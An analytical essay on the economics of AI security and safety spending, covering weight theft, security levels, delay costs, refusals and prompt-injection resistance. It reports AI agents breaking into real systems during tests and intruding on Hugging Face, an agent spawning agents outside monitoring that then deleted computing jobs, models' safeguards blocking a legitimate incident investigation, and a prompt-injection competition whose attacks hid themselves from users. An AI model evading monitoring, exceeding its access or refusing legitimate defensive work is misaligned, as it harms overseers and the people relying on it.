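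Researchers need to examine weights, move them between machines, test changes and compare results with colleagues. This work takes longer if the machines have no outside connection and few people may use them. Rosen told the Financial Times that isolating systems, controlling suppliers more tightly and limiting employees' access could slow model development. Commercial developers also cannot keep every copy of a model offline, because customers expect to reach it online at any hour.

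This explanation predicts quite well where developers have stopped. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that levels 1 and 2 impose little burden and that a company can probably reach level 3 without becoming unrecognisable, while levels 4 and 5 would change how it operates. They are describing the protection of insights and expect protecting weights to conflict less with productivity, but the order of difficulty is probably similar. A developer that added protection until it began to hurt research would stop near level 3.

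Lost research time is a weaker explanation for why the companies may not have fully reached level 3. Many of the measures on Anthropic's list, such as hardware security keys and hourly logins for powerful accounts, are a nuisance but would hardly make a company fall behind its competitors. Gupta reports that Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, thinks developers "could do a lot more".

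Anthropic's recent work suggests that she is right. According to Mathur, by the end of November 2026 the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It was also using Claude to help replace other companies' software with its own. Since Anthropic could make that many repairs, its security had not been as strong as it could have been. But AI tools found many of these problems, so the company might not have been able to find them a year or two earlier. Amodei said the number was typical of what such tools were uncovering across the industry.

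The research time that security takes up is the explanation most closely tied to racing. Competition may also weaken security indirectly. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's August report says that protecting weights is getting harder partly because developers are rapidly adding computing power at providers with uneven security. A developer that needs chips quickly is less able to turn down a provider with poor security, and each new data centre is another place from which weights could be stolen.

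### Who loses when a thief copies a model

A developer whose weights are copied still has the original, so its loss depends on what the thief does with the copy. A company that sold cheap access to the stolen model would take customers from the developer, but an intelligence agency that used it to break into foreign networks probably wouldn't. Developers may therefore lose the least to the attackers who are hardest to stop.

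Suppose, with invented numbers, that better defences would cost a developer $200 million a year and reduce the yearly chance of a state stealing its model weights from 10% to 2%. If a theft would cost the developer $1 billion, the defences would save it an average of $80 million a year, which is less than they cost. If the same theft would cost everyone else $10 billion, the defences would also save the public an average of $800 million a year, but the developer has no financial reason to count that saving.

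The fear about encryption that surrounded the Financial Times report is a current example of how stolen models could harm people other than their developers. US officials had disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had developed software able to break some encryption standards, though the officials called the risk neither immediate nor widespread. If a foreign agency stole a model with that ability, the victims would include banks, diplomats and people with private messages. RAND says more generally that developers have always had a commercial reason to secure their models, and that public safety is an additional reason that may call for stronger protection.

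Cost and difficulty seem to hold back protection even where the developer would bear much of the loss from a theft, which suggests that indifference to the public is not the whole explanation. Training techniques are an example, because a thief would most obviously use them to catch up with the developer. Yet when Anthropic announced its delay in November 2026, it was still only planning to move more of its research into secure environments to protect such techniques. The evidence is imperfect, since stolen techniques could also help someone build a dangerous model.

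A developer might also expect a stolen model to lose its value quickly. If the computing power needed for a given performance still halves every eight months, a thief who waited a year could train an equally good model with about a third of the original computing power, and after two years with an eighth. Amodei puts the gap between American and Chinese models at six to 12 months in general, which limits how much time a Chinese developer could save with one theft. According to ai.rud.is, freely available models such as GLM 5.3 are already as capable as Anthropic's Mythos 5. If so, stealing Mythos 5 would gain a thief little, but Amodei's estimate implies that a gap remains.

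It is odd for a company in a race to justify weak security by saying that its models soon become outdated. If a lead of a few months is valuable enough to race for, it is also worth protecting. The justification makes more sense if the likely thief is not the rival that the developer is racing. For example, OpenAI's position against Anthropic might hardly change if a foreign state stole OpenAI's latest model.

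A stolen model also becomes harmless more slowly than it becomes obsolete. A hacker can use it to exploit a software flaw until someone fixes the flaw and everyone installs the update. A thief could also use the model to help build a stronger one, or return to steal its successor. Rapid obsolescence therefore reduces the developer's loss from theft more than the public's, and widens the gap between what protection is worth to each of them.

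### Thefts that nobody notices

A developer whose weights have been copied still has them, so it may not notice the theft. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which somebody irreversibly leaked one of the most capable models of its time, citing news reports about models from Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024. Both leaks became known because the models appeared in public, which a spy would try to avoid. ynet noted that the Financial Times report gave no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen a model from either company, but the absence of known thefts by states is weak evidence that none has happened.

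Anthropic has been slow to notice other security failures. A tip revealed the contractors' access. In a letter to the company, the office of Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote that the earliest of the model break-ins Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 had happened in April and gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic began searching its test records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. In another case, an employee's AI agent started more agents outside the company's monitoring, and Anthropic learned of them only because one deleted a large number of computing jobs, according to ai.rud.is. None of these incidents was a theft of weights, but a thief would try harder to stay hidden.

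A theft that nobody discovers brings no lawsuits or bad press, so it harms the developer less than a public one. It also gives the developer no reason to improve security. After a year with no known theft, the managers who set the next security budget can't tell whether the defences worked, nobody attacked, or a spy stole the weights undetected.

Difficulty of detection is a weaker excuse for losing weights than for losing ideas, because the size of weights makes their theft easier to catch. Two terabytes take about four and a half hours to leave a building at a billion bits a second. If the developer limits outgoing traffic to a million bits a second, the same transfer takes about 185 days, which gives its security staff much longer to notice. Anthropic uses limits of this kind. Such limits don't stop an employee from leaving with an insight in their head, and a thief with physical access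 to a machine might avoid the network altogether.

### What a company cannot do alone

A determined state can spend years on one target, recruit an employee or tamper with equipment before it arrives. A company has no intelligence service to warn it of such plans. Rosen argues that developers need classified threat assessments and expertise from the US government. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also think some measures at levels 4 and 5 might be impossible without government help.

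This convincingly explains why no developer has reached level 5, and it would apply to a monopolist too, but it is a poor reason for stopping at level 3. Many states and criminal groups are less capable than the best intelligence agencies, and stronger defences would keep out more of them. Even the best agencies would have to spend more and run a greater risk of being caught. Developers can also start now on the parts that take longest. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise developers that expect to need the higher levels to plan their buildings, staff vetting and supplier checks years ahead.

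Anthropic is probably right to call the defence of its models a matter of national security, but describing it that way also shifts part of the cost to taxpayers. Neuberger wants governments to make the companies do more, while Rosen wants governments to give them more help. The two proposals are compatible, since a government could demand better protection and supply what companies can't provide themselves.

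Of the five explanations, the research time lost to security and the public's share of the harm best explain why developers stop near level 3. The short life of a stolen model and the difficulty of noticing a theft make the developer's own loss look even smaller. None of the five is a good reason for falling short of level 3 itself. That shortfall may have more to do with how quickly these companies have added staff, suppliers and data centres.

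### The case against adopting level 5 alone

Even if level 5 became possible, there is a serious argument that a careful developer should not adopt it alone if doing so would make its research much slower. If it did, less careful rivals would set the pace, as Anthropic argued when it dropped its promise to pause, and the careful developer would lose influence over the industry. Thieves would steal from the companies that had not slowed down, so about as many models would be stolen.

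Anthropic already reasons this way about level 4. It also recommends that the industry protect against insiders, including the chief executive, but does not promise to do so alone.

If three developers have equally good models, and each has an independent 20% chance of losing its weights in a given year, the chance that at least one loses them is about 49%. If one developer makes theft impossible and the others do nothing, the chance falls only to 36%. If all three halve their own risk instead, it falls to 27%. The lone developer's effort is even less useful when thieves can switch targets, because a thief it repels then attacks another developer.

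That calculation depends on the models being equally good. When one developer is clearly ahead, its weights are the ones most worth stealing, and a thief who turns to a competitor gets a weaker model. The leader also has some time to spare, so the argument for waiting is weakest in its case. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi says Anthropic should at least try very hard to meet the standards it says everyone should be required to meet. If those standards describe what it would take to keep the world safe, anything less is not enough by Anthropic's own account. He cites Peter Wildeford's view that if Anthropic fails to meet them even while in the lead, it would mean that voluntary self-governance had largely failed.

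A developer that falls behind may also lose less influence than the argument assumes. Amodei himself writes that good practice still spreads from a company that is not in the lead, though less powerfully. Other companies can use a security method that works, whoever invented it, and if a developer showed that level 5 was practical, they could no longer use impracticality as an excuse. But that developer would probably need to stay fairly close to the frontier, since a method that protects a small, outdated model might not work for a large one with millions of customers.

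Weak security could also defeat the purpose of staying ahead. Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not be the first to build the most powerful AI. If a company with that aim builds a model faster but guards its weights poorly, a state that steals them also benefits from the company's speed. At his estimate of the gap between American and Chinese models, a six-week delay uses up about 12 to 23 percent of the lead, whereas a theft might erase nearly all of it. If a theft would erase the whole lead, six weeks of security work preserves more of the lead than it uses up, on average, if it lowers the chance of theft by more than 12 to 23 percentage points. The calculation is rough, and the case for delay is weaker if a spy could get an equally good model from another American company, which brings back the problem of the weakest defender.

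A developer can also choose something between level 3 everywhere and level 5 everywhere. It can put its most dangerous models on isolated machines, as Anthropic has begun to do with its restricted clusters, and leave older models and most employees under lighter rules. It can also set a higher security level for weights than for insights, which avoids some of the most disruptive limits on how researchers talk to one another. The argument against acting alone is strong for a developer that is already behind and would have to put its entire business under level 5 at once, but it gives OpenAI and Anthropic much less reason to keep their current security levels.

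## What safety and security cost a developer

Even a developer that cares only about its own money should buy some protection, and economists have a standard way to calculate how much. In *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002), Gordon and Loeb describe a firm that minimizes the sum of its security spending and its remaining expected loss from a breach, which is the probability of a breach multiplied by the damage it would do. Early spending buys the most protection because the firm can fix its worst and cheapest problems first. The firm stops when another dollar of spending would reduce the expected loss by less than a dollar.

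For the functions they study, the best amount to spend never exceeds about 37% of the loss the firm would expect if it spent nothing, and is often much lower. They also find that a firm should not always spend the most on its most vulnerable information, since some is so vulnerable that protecting it costs more than it saves. Tsoy uses one of the same functions for accidents caused by AI models, so the reasoning applies to safety as well as security.

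Mathematicians have extended the 37% limit to other functions, but it does not always hold. Later researchers dropped one of the model's conditions and found cases where a firm should spend up to 100% of its expected loss. For example, a defence that works either completely or not at all is worth buying at any price below the loss it prevents. Some measures at RAND's higher security levels may be like this, since a single forgotten internet connection is enough to undo a network's isolation.

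Consider a developer whose chance of losing its model weights in a given year is 0.1/(0.1*z* + 1), with *z* in millions of dollars. The formula is invented, but it has the right general shape. Spending nothing leaves a 10% risk. The first $10 million halves that to 5%, and halving it again takes another $20 million. If a theft would cost *L* million dollars, the total to minimise is

*z* + 0.1*L*/(0.1*z* + 1)

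which is lowest when

*z* = √*L* − 10

A theft that would cost the developer $1 billion (*L* = 1,000) justifies spending about $21.6 million on security, which leaves a 3.2% risk of theft. If the total loss, including the developer's, would be $10 billion, it justifies spending $90 million, which leaves a 1% risk. The additional $68 million would prevent expected losses of about $216 million a year, but most of that benefit would go to other people. The calculation doesn't include competition from rivals, so the difference in spending comes entirely from the externality.

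Anthropic's directors have some freedom to narrow this gap. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that it is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people it affects and a stated public purpose. The directors can therefore count some of the other $9 billion, but the requirement doesn't specify how much.

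### When security also takes time

Security costs a racing developer time as well as money. If every dollar spent on security also causes a dollar's worth of delay, security has effectively doubled in price, and the developer buys less of it. This is what happens in the example when a theft would cost the developer $1 billion:

| Cost of delay for each $1 of security spending | Best spending | Remaining yearly risk |
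|---|---|---|
| None | $21.6 million | 3.2% |
| $1 | $12.4 million | 4.5% |
| $3 | $5.8 million | 6.3% |
| $9 | Nothing | 10% |

Society also bears some of this cost, because people wait longer for a useful product. But when a late developer loses a prize to a rival, the rival gains what the developer loses. In Gan's model, this kind of transfer makes up most of the cost of a month's delay. A race therefore gives developers a second reason to underspend on safety and security, in addition to the one a monopolist already has.

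Anthropic's filings for its share sale in November 2026 suggest that delaying new models can be expensive. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that, in the draft prospectus shown to investors in September, the company said new models drive customers' usage and therefore its revenue. It called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases inherent to staying at the frontier. In the public version, it warned that its precautions "could slow our capability gains" relative to rivals that accept no such limits. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reported that more than 80% of the company's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old.

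The 80% figure is too high an estimate of what the company would lose by releasing a model late, because many customers who move to the newest Claude model would otherwise have kept using the previous one. Revenue growth gives a better estimate. Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 47% higher than in the second, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). If all of that growth came from new models, and postponing a release by six weeks delayed the growth by the same amount, revenue would be about 16% lower than without the delay, or about $2.8 billion lower in a quarter the size of the third.

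The true figure could be much lower, because companies also find new uses for models they already have, or higher, if customers leave for a competitor's newer model and never return. Any figure near $2.8 billion is far larger than the tens of millions in the security example, which may be why Arora talked about speed, not budgets.

Lost revenue would also hurt Anthropic's profits more than those of a company that could easily cut its costs. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by usage, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks from AI* (2026). But Anthropic has to pay for much of its computing capacity whether customers use it or not. It owes $69.8 billion within 12 months for purchases and leases, nearly all of them for computing and infrastructure.

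Accidents and thefts also delay development. After its models broke into real systems during tests, Anthropic suspended certain cybersecurity tests and some of its riskier training exercises. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face intrusion. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) noted that Anthropic also warned investors it might have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense" if dangerous abilities emerged after release. If the theft in the example also halted the developer's work for six weeks, at a cost of $2.8 billion, the developer's own loss would rise to $3.8 billion. The best amount for it to spend on precautions would then rise from $21.6 million to about $52 million. A developer that counts the delays from precautions but not those from accidents and thefts will therefore spend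 too little, even by its own standards.

A prospectus is an awkward source on these questions. Companies list nearly everything that could go wrong, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so "could slow" is not an estimate. A prospectus is also meant to sell shares. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a blog post by thezvi, argues that Anthropic played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety because it wanted to sound like a normal company. The post also describes Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and says the company told investors it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do this. A company that believes this will consider any delay to research very damaging.

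### Staff and computing power

The direct costs are smaller. Anthropic moved roughly 250 people to security and related work in 2026. If each costs $1 million a year, together they would cost $250 million a year, which is less than the company's revenue for a day and a half at its third-quarter rate. Some equipment costs even less. Two $50 security keys for each of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees at the end of September would cost about half a million dollars.

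The work those employees would otherwise have done may be worth much more than their pay. thezvi notes that Anthropic had more than $6.6 million in yearly revenue per employee. At that rate, moving 250 employees would cost the company $1.65 billion a year. That estimate is probably too high, because most of the revenue comes from existing models, which keep selling when an engineer changes jobs. But a few of the people who train new models may be worth more than the average, and Anthropic moved some of them too.

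Anthropic told investors that safety work is "resource-intensive", that its return is unclear, and that the company must divide limited funds among computing power, expensive staff and safety. Its draft prospectus did not give a figure for safety spending. Cash was not an obvious limit, since the company held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on September 30, before the share sale. But it had also committed about $895 billion to buying and leasing computing capacity. The company probably weighs safety spending against the chips the same money could buy.

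In September, Anthropic said that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July had gone to safety, as Wang and Soni reported. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, and 6% of that would be about $540 million, or 3% of its revenue in that period. One week may not be typical, but if the share was similar throughout, the computing power used for safety must have cost considerably less than $540 million, because much of Anthropic's computing power served customers.

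Safeguards on a released model use computing power every time somebody asks it a question. Engineers can reduce this overhead quickly, as Anthropic's filters against help with chemical and biological weapons show. The filters are smaller AI models, called classifiers, that check what users write and what the main model replies. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reported that an early version increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7% and refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary requests.

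A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) described a cheaper design. A simple check, based partly on the main model's internal activity, screens every conversation and sends only suspicious ones to a more expensive classifier. Anthropic put the additional computing cost at about 1%, and the system refused about one ordinary request in 2,000. For a model that costs $1 billion a year to run, the new design would cut the cost of the filters from $237 million to about $10 million.

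The cost of a safeguard, such as a filter, can fall over time. The first version may be expensive because nobody has yet had a reason to make it efficient. Competition gives a developer that has decided to keep its filters a strong reason to make them cheaper, but it also gives others a reason to wait until somebody else has done the work.

### Refusals and lost customers

Tsoy assumes that more safety training never makes a model less useful, because it only helps the model find the right balance between caution and helpfulness. The improvement in Anthropic's filters fits that assumption quite well, but few customers have a legitimate reason to ask how to make a biological weapon. In cybersecurity, by contrast, an attacker and a defender may need help with the same malicious code, and a filter that sees only the request can't reliably tell them apart.

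Hugging Face's staff ran into this problem in July 2026, while investigating an intrusion that turned out to be the work of OpenAI's agents. They tried to analyse the attack with leading American models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work. They instead used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to analyse and contain the attack, according to Straight Arrow News' *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn't invited*. The safeguards therefore lost American developers a customer during an emergency.

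The fees from one investigation were probably trivial. The more serious problem for the developer is that security teams now have a reason to keep another model ready in case their usual one refuses. Competitors can also use the episode in their marketing. Nvidia, which makes AI chips, cited the attack when it formed an alliance with 36 other technology companies to share open models and defensive tools. Microsoft and SpaceX joined, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not members. Nvidia promised defenders AI tools they could inspect, modify and run on their own machines.

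The refusals also did less to protect the public because attackers can download GLM 5.2 as easily as Hugging Face did. A developer could avoid some of these losses by checking who its customers are and relaxing the filters for established security teams. This would take staff, and someone might steal a trusted customer's account, but the developer would keep the sale.

One case is weak evidence of how often refusals drive customers away. Airbnb, Uber and Coinbase have also adopted Chinese open-weight models, but because they were cheaper. Straight Arrow News reports that these models cost 60 to 90% less than American alternatives. A developer that blamed its safeguards for every customer lost to a Chinese model would greatly overestimate how many customers the safeguards drive away.

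Blocking customers who break the rules is expensive, and the cost is easier to measure. Anthropic estimated that 5 to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be violating its usage policies or commercial terms, according to The Indian Express. Its revenue over those months was $33.24 billion, so these customers paid it between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. Anthropic keeps earning money from such customers while it investigates them, then restricts or blocks their access.

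Those billions are an upper bound on what stricter enforcement would have cost. Some violations of commercial terms have nothing to do with safety, and Anthropic could have used the chips for other customers when it was short of computing power. Even so, better safety work directly reduces revenue here. The company expects the share to fall as its enforcement improves, but says the effect on growth is uncertain.

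### Releases held back

Keeping a finished model from customers is costly, as three models from 2026 illustrate. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners in April. On September 28, OpenAI stopped the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*. The model had done poorly in safety evaluations, Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reported. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was still being evaluated when Anthropic filed its public prospectus in late October, thezvi noted. Developers also test every model before release for ordinary commercial reasons, so only part of a wait like Argon's is a cost of safety.

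OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so its customers waited roughly two to six weeks longer than planned for a new flagship model. The delay matters because new models lose their advantage quickly. Yeni Şafak cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open models trail closed ones by about four months. If competitors' progress does not depend on seeing the withheld model, a six-week wait uses up about a third of the time in which its developer could sell a model that has no free equivalent.

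Prices also fall while a developer delays a model's release. According to Morningstar's data, which Yeni Şafak also cites, the price of processing text with AI fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in the autumn of 2026, or about 15% a month. Some of that fall may reflect customers moving to cheaper models, and the best models seem to keep their prices for longer. In September, for instance, Anthropic cut the price of its Claude Opus models by 20%.

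Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview suggests that a developer can afford to hold back a model. Its revenue grew by 145% in the second quarter, when the restriction began. Revenue might have grown faster with a general release, unless the company was short of chips, as OpenAI suggested. Growth slowed to 45 to 47% in the third quarter, which thezvi blames on a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with OpenAI's. He adds that users disliked several versions of Opus. If he is right, falling behind in quality can hurt revenue within a few months, and caution would be much more expensive if it made a developer fall behind.

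Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on September 22, ten days after Amodei called for slower progress. The company said it was concerned about future models that could fully automate AI research, for which existing safety measures would not be enough. That position is consistent with Amodei's proposal. It also let Anthropic compete with GPT-6 Astra immediately and postpone the expensive restraint.

### What breaches cost other companies

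A developer deciding how much to spend on security needs an estimate of *L*, the loss from a breach. Researchers have studied such losses for more than 20 years, mostly at companies that lost customers' data. *The Effect of Internet Security Breach Announcements on Market Value* (Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan, 2004) found that breached companies lost an average of 2.1% of their stock market value within two days of the announcement. *The Economic Cost of Publicly Announced Information Security Breaches* (Campbell, Gordon and colleagues, 2003) found a significant fall only when intruders had reached confidential information.

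More recent studies found similar results. *Risk Management, Firm Reputation, and the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms* (Kamiya, Kang and colleagues, 2021) found that shareholders lost about 1% on average when attackers stole customers' financial information, and no significant amount when they did not. Sales afterwards grew more slowly at large companies and retailers. *Examining the Costs and Causes of Cyber Incidents* (Romanosky, 2016) found that the direct costs of a typical incident were less than $200,000, or about 0.4% of the company's yearly revenue.

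These percentages give very different answers for an AI developer. Anthropic's revenue over the 12 months to September 2026 was about $35 billion, so a loss of 0.4% would be $140 million. In the worked example, that justifies spending only about $2 million. At the offer price of its shares, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion. A loss of 1% of that would be $11 billion, which justifies spending about $95 million. A company whose value rests mostly on expected growth has much more to lose from a fall in its share price than from the bills that follow a breach. Selling shares to the public might therefore improve security, since investors can punish a careless company within minutes by selling its shares.

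People can react to a breach only if they hear about it, so the studies cover only incidents that became public. The kind of information stolen also matters. A stolen card number harms a customer, who may then leave, but customers lose nothing directly when somebody copies Claude's weights. The findings on confidential data probably apply quite well to a leak of customers' conversations with an AI model, but they are a poor guide to the cost of stolen weights, and an even poorer one to the cost of a model that breaks into somebody else's systems.

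In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst named Rolfes suggests that such a failure would affect investors through legal liability, stricter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployments and damage to business customers' trust. He expects the possible damage from one failure to grow as models act more independently, and notes that safety is central to Anthropic's brand.

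So far, publicised failures have done little visible damage to Anthropic's sales. It disclosed its models' break-ins on July 30, and its revenue still rose by 47% that quarter. By September, more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year, up from about 950 a year earlier. Investors could read about the break-ins in the prospectus, yet Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 it had first planned, and they opened at $111.50 on the first day of trading. Sales and the share price might have been higher without the incidents, and a more harmful incident could produce a very different reaction. OpenAI has no publicly traded shares, so nobody can use a share price to measure what the Hugging Face intrusion cost it.

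A developer can also lose money because of somebody else's mistake. Anthropic warned that a serious incident involving any leading AI model could damage the reputation of the whole industry and lead to sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic's own security spending cannot remove that risk. Because the whole industry shares the risk, a developer that pays to prevent an accident also benefits its rivals, who pay nothing towards the cost.

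## Whether customers pay for safer AI

A developer could recover some of its spending on safety and security if customers paid more for a safer product. The classic argument that they won't dates from 2001 and concerns ordinary software. In *Why Information Security is Hard*, the computer scientist Ross Anderson blamed insecure software at least as much on bad incentives as on bad engineering.

### Why insecure software sold well

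Software markets tend to reward the company that wins many users early. A program becomes more useful as more people adopt it, and customers who have built their work around it find it expensive to leave. Anderson cites a result from economics that a company's customers are worth the total cost of switching them all to a competitor. If 1,000 customers would each have to spend $500 to switch, they are worth $500,000 to whichever company signs them up first.

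In such a market, he argued, it is rational to "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". A company that spends an extra year fixing security flaws may find its intended customers locked into a competitor's flawed program. Security can also slow growth. A company that sells an operating system needs other companies to write programs for it, and strict security makes their work harder. Anderson and Moore add in *Information Security Economics* that once such a company dominates its market, it may provide more security than users need, to make leaving even harder.

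Flaws still cause losses, but sellers can often leave users to bear them. In Anderson's example from banking, American banks had to prove a customer wrong when the customer disputed a cash machine withdrawal. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the burden of proof was on the customer, and meeting it was almost impossible. Banks there became careless and suffered much more fraud than American banks, even though they spent more on security. A company's security budget can therefore be a poor guide to how secure it is.

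### Used cars and AI agents

Customers could still reward careful companies if they could recognise them. Anderson uses the economist George Akerlof's used-car market to explain what happens when customers can't. In Anderson's version, 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each are for sale, and only the sellers know which are which.

A buyer who has an even chance of getting a good car worth $3,000 or a bad one worth $1,000 will pay at most the average, $2,000. Nobody sells a good car for that, so only bad cars remain for sale. Once buyers notice, the price falls to $1,000. Good cars go unsold, although buyers would have paid $3,000 for one they could recognise.

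The collapse is complete because the example assumes that a good car is worth as much to its owner as to a buyer. If the owners of good cars would accept $1,800, all 200 cars could sell for $2,000. Hidden quality drives out good products only when buyers will pay less for a product of unknown quality than the seller of a good one can accept.

AI agents that read web pages present buyers with a similar problem, because an attacker can hide malicious instructions in a page. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 such attacks on 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, both of which now have successors. More capable models were only slightly more resistant on the whole, so buyers can't rely on a model's capability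 to judge how secure it is.

Take a company choosing between two agents with these success rates. Either agent would save it $100,000 a year in labour. Attackers will target the agent 1,000 times a year, and each successful attack will cost the company $1,000. (Only the success rates are real.)

| | Resistant agent | Vulnerable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeed | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Yearly loss from attacks | $5,000 | $85,000 |
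| Yearly value to the buyer | $95,000 | $15,000 |
| Developer's yearly cost per customer | $60,000 | $10,000 |

A buyer who can't tell a resistant agent from a vulnerable one will pay at most the average value, $55,000. The resistant agent costs $60,000 to provide, so its developer loses $5,000 on every customer at that price and has to stop offering it. Buyers then expect the vulnerable agent and pay no more than $15,000. If they could tell the two apart, they would pay well over $60,000 for the resistant one, and both they and its developer would be better off.

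Unlike the owner of a used car, a developer chooses how good its product is, so it is more likely to keep selling its agent and do less security work on the next version than to leave the market. Buyers may not notice the weaker security even after months of use. In most of the competition's scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent's final reply gave the user no sign of it. Anderson and Moore point out that the market for security can be even worse than the one for used cars, because sometimes the seller doesn't know how secure its product is either.

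Public tests are the obvious remedy, but Anderson observed that sellers at the time chose and paid the evaluators of their own products, and looked for the most lenient ones. AI developers helped to sponsor the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, though the organisers made favouritism harder by hiding the models' names from the attackers. The competition's success rates are too high to use as forecasts, because participants could see the conversation they were attacking and knew exactly which action to trigger. Real attackers usually know much less.

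### What differs when the product is an AI model

In 2001, a software company that fixed a flaw had to wait for each customer to install the update. Most customers now use the leading AI models over the internet, so a developer can update its own copy and protect them all within hours. Early flaws therefore do less harm, which makes early release more tempting. But a fix can't retrieve files that an attacker has already taken or reach an open-weight model that a customer has downloaded. Vulnerability to hidden instructions is also hard to fix with a single update. Dziemian and colleagues found general attack strategies that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and against several families of models.

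Business customers can switch AI models more easily than they could switch operating systems. According to Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up*, OpenRouter, a company that gives developers access to many models, analysed about 120,000 companies that use Anthropic's and OpenAI's tools. Anthropic's share of their spending on the two developers fell from three-quarters at the start of 2026 to about half in September. David Zhu, who runs the software company Reevo, said his company was moving towards OpenAI to save money and depend less on any one developer, and that its preference could change again.

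By Anderson's reasoning, customers who can easily switch are worth less to the company that signs them up first, so it has less reason to release a product before it is secure. These customers can also punish a developer by leaving after an accident, but they can just as easily leave a careful developer for a cheaper one. Ordinary users may be less likely to switch, because an assistant that has stored their conversations and preferences is harder to give up (Zou 2026, *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*).

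### When the buyer suffers the accidents

Tsoy's model, in which deployers such as travel agencies bear the cost of their chatbots' mistakes, gives the best reason to expect customers to pay for safety. It has four stages:

1. The developer decides how much safety training to do, which benefits every deployer.
2. Each deployer negotiates its fee with the developer separately.
3. Each deployer decides how much safety training to add, which benefits only its own product.
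4. The deployers decide how much to sell, and prices adjust until customers buy it all.

Everyone looks ahead, so the developer chooses its training knowing how it will affect the fees. In Tsoy's formula, accidents add *b*/*S*^β to the cost of each sale, where *S* is the amount of useful safety training behind the deployer's version of the model and β is how quickly training helps. Suppose each additional unit of training costs the deployer λ, and *A* is how much profit it loses when its cost per sale rises by one unit. It stops adding training when the next unit would cost more than it saves, which happens at

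*S* = (β*b*A/λ)^(1/(1 + β))

Competition among deployers affects *A*. When an agency has fewer accidents and wins customers from its rivals, its profit rises by more than the industry's, because part of the gain comes from those rivals. Deployers therefore do more safety training than would maximise industry profit. This is somewhat like companies advertising mainly to take customers from one another, but the extra training also gives the public safer chatbots.

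More competition can still reduce the total amount of safety training. When more agencies divide the market, each sells less and earns less on each sale, so reducing accidents saves it less money. The table applies Tsoy's formulas to agencies with moderately similar services (0.5 on a scale from unrelated to identical), with β set to 1. The amounts are relative to what each agency would choose if only two competed.

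| Competing agencies | Safety training behind each chatbot | Amount that would maximise industry profit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 87 |
| 5 | 83 | 54 |
| 10 | 67 | 33 |

With ten agencies, each chatbot gets twice as much training as would maximize the agencies' joint profits, but a third less than it would get with only two agencies. These figures apply while the agencies still do some of the training themselves. With enough agencies, the developer does all the training, because one improvement serves every customer, and total training then rises with the number of agencies.

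"More than would maximise industry profit" is also a low standard. Industry profit does not include customers' welfare, and even the broader measure of welfare in Tsoy's main analysis leaves out the direct harm to customers from accidents. The result means that deployers compete on safety, though they may still provide too little.

The developer has to share the gain from its safety training with the deployers. Suppose it gets half, and doubling the benefit of training takes four times as much data. In Tsoy's formulas, it then collects a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry and contributes half as much safety. If the deployers are doing some training of their own, they make up the difference. Their chatbots are just as safe but cost more, because each deployer pays separately for work the developer could have done once. If the deployers do no training, any shortfall remains,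 although their demand for safety may be strong enough to prevent one.

Deployers would together be willing to pay the developer for more training. But each negotiates alone, and any extra training it paid for would also improve its rivals' chatbots.

A developer also captures less of the benefit if it charges for each use instead of a flat subscription. A usage fee raises a deployer's cost per sale, which weakens it against its rivals. The deployer loses more profit than the developer receives, so it will agree to pay less in total. In the example with five agencies, charging by use would reduce the developer's share of the benefit by about 14%. Anthropic gets most of its revenue from customers who pay by usage, so it may have the weaker of the two incentives.

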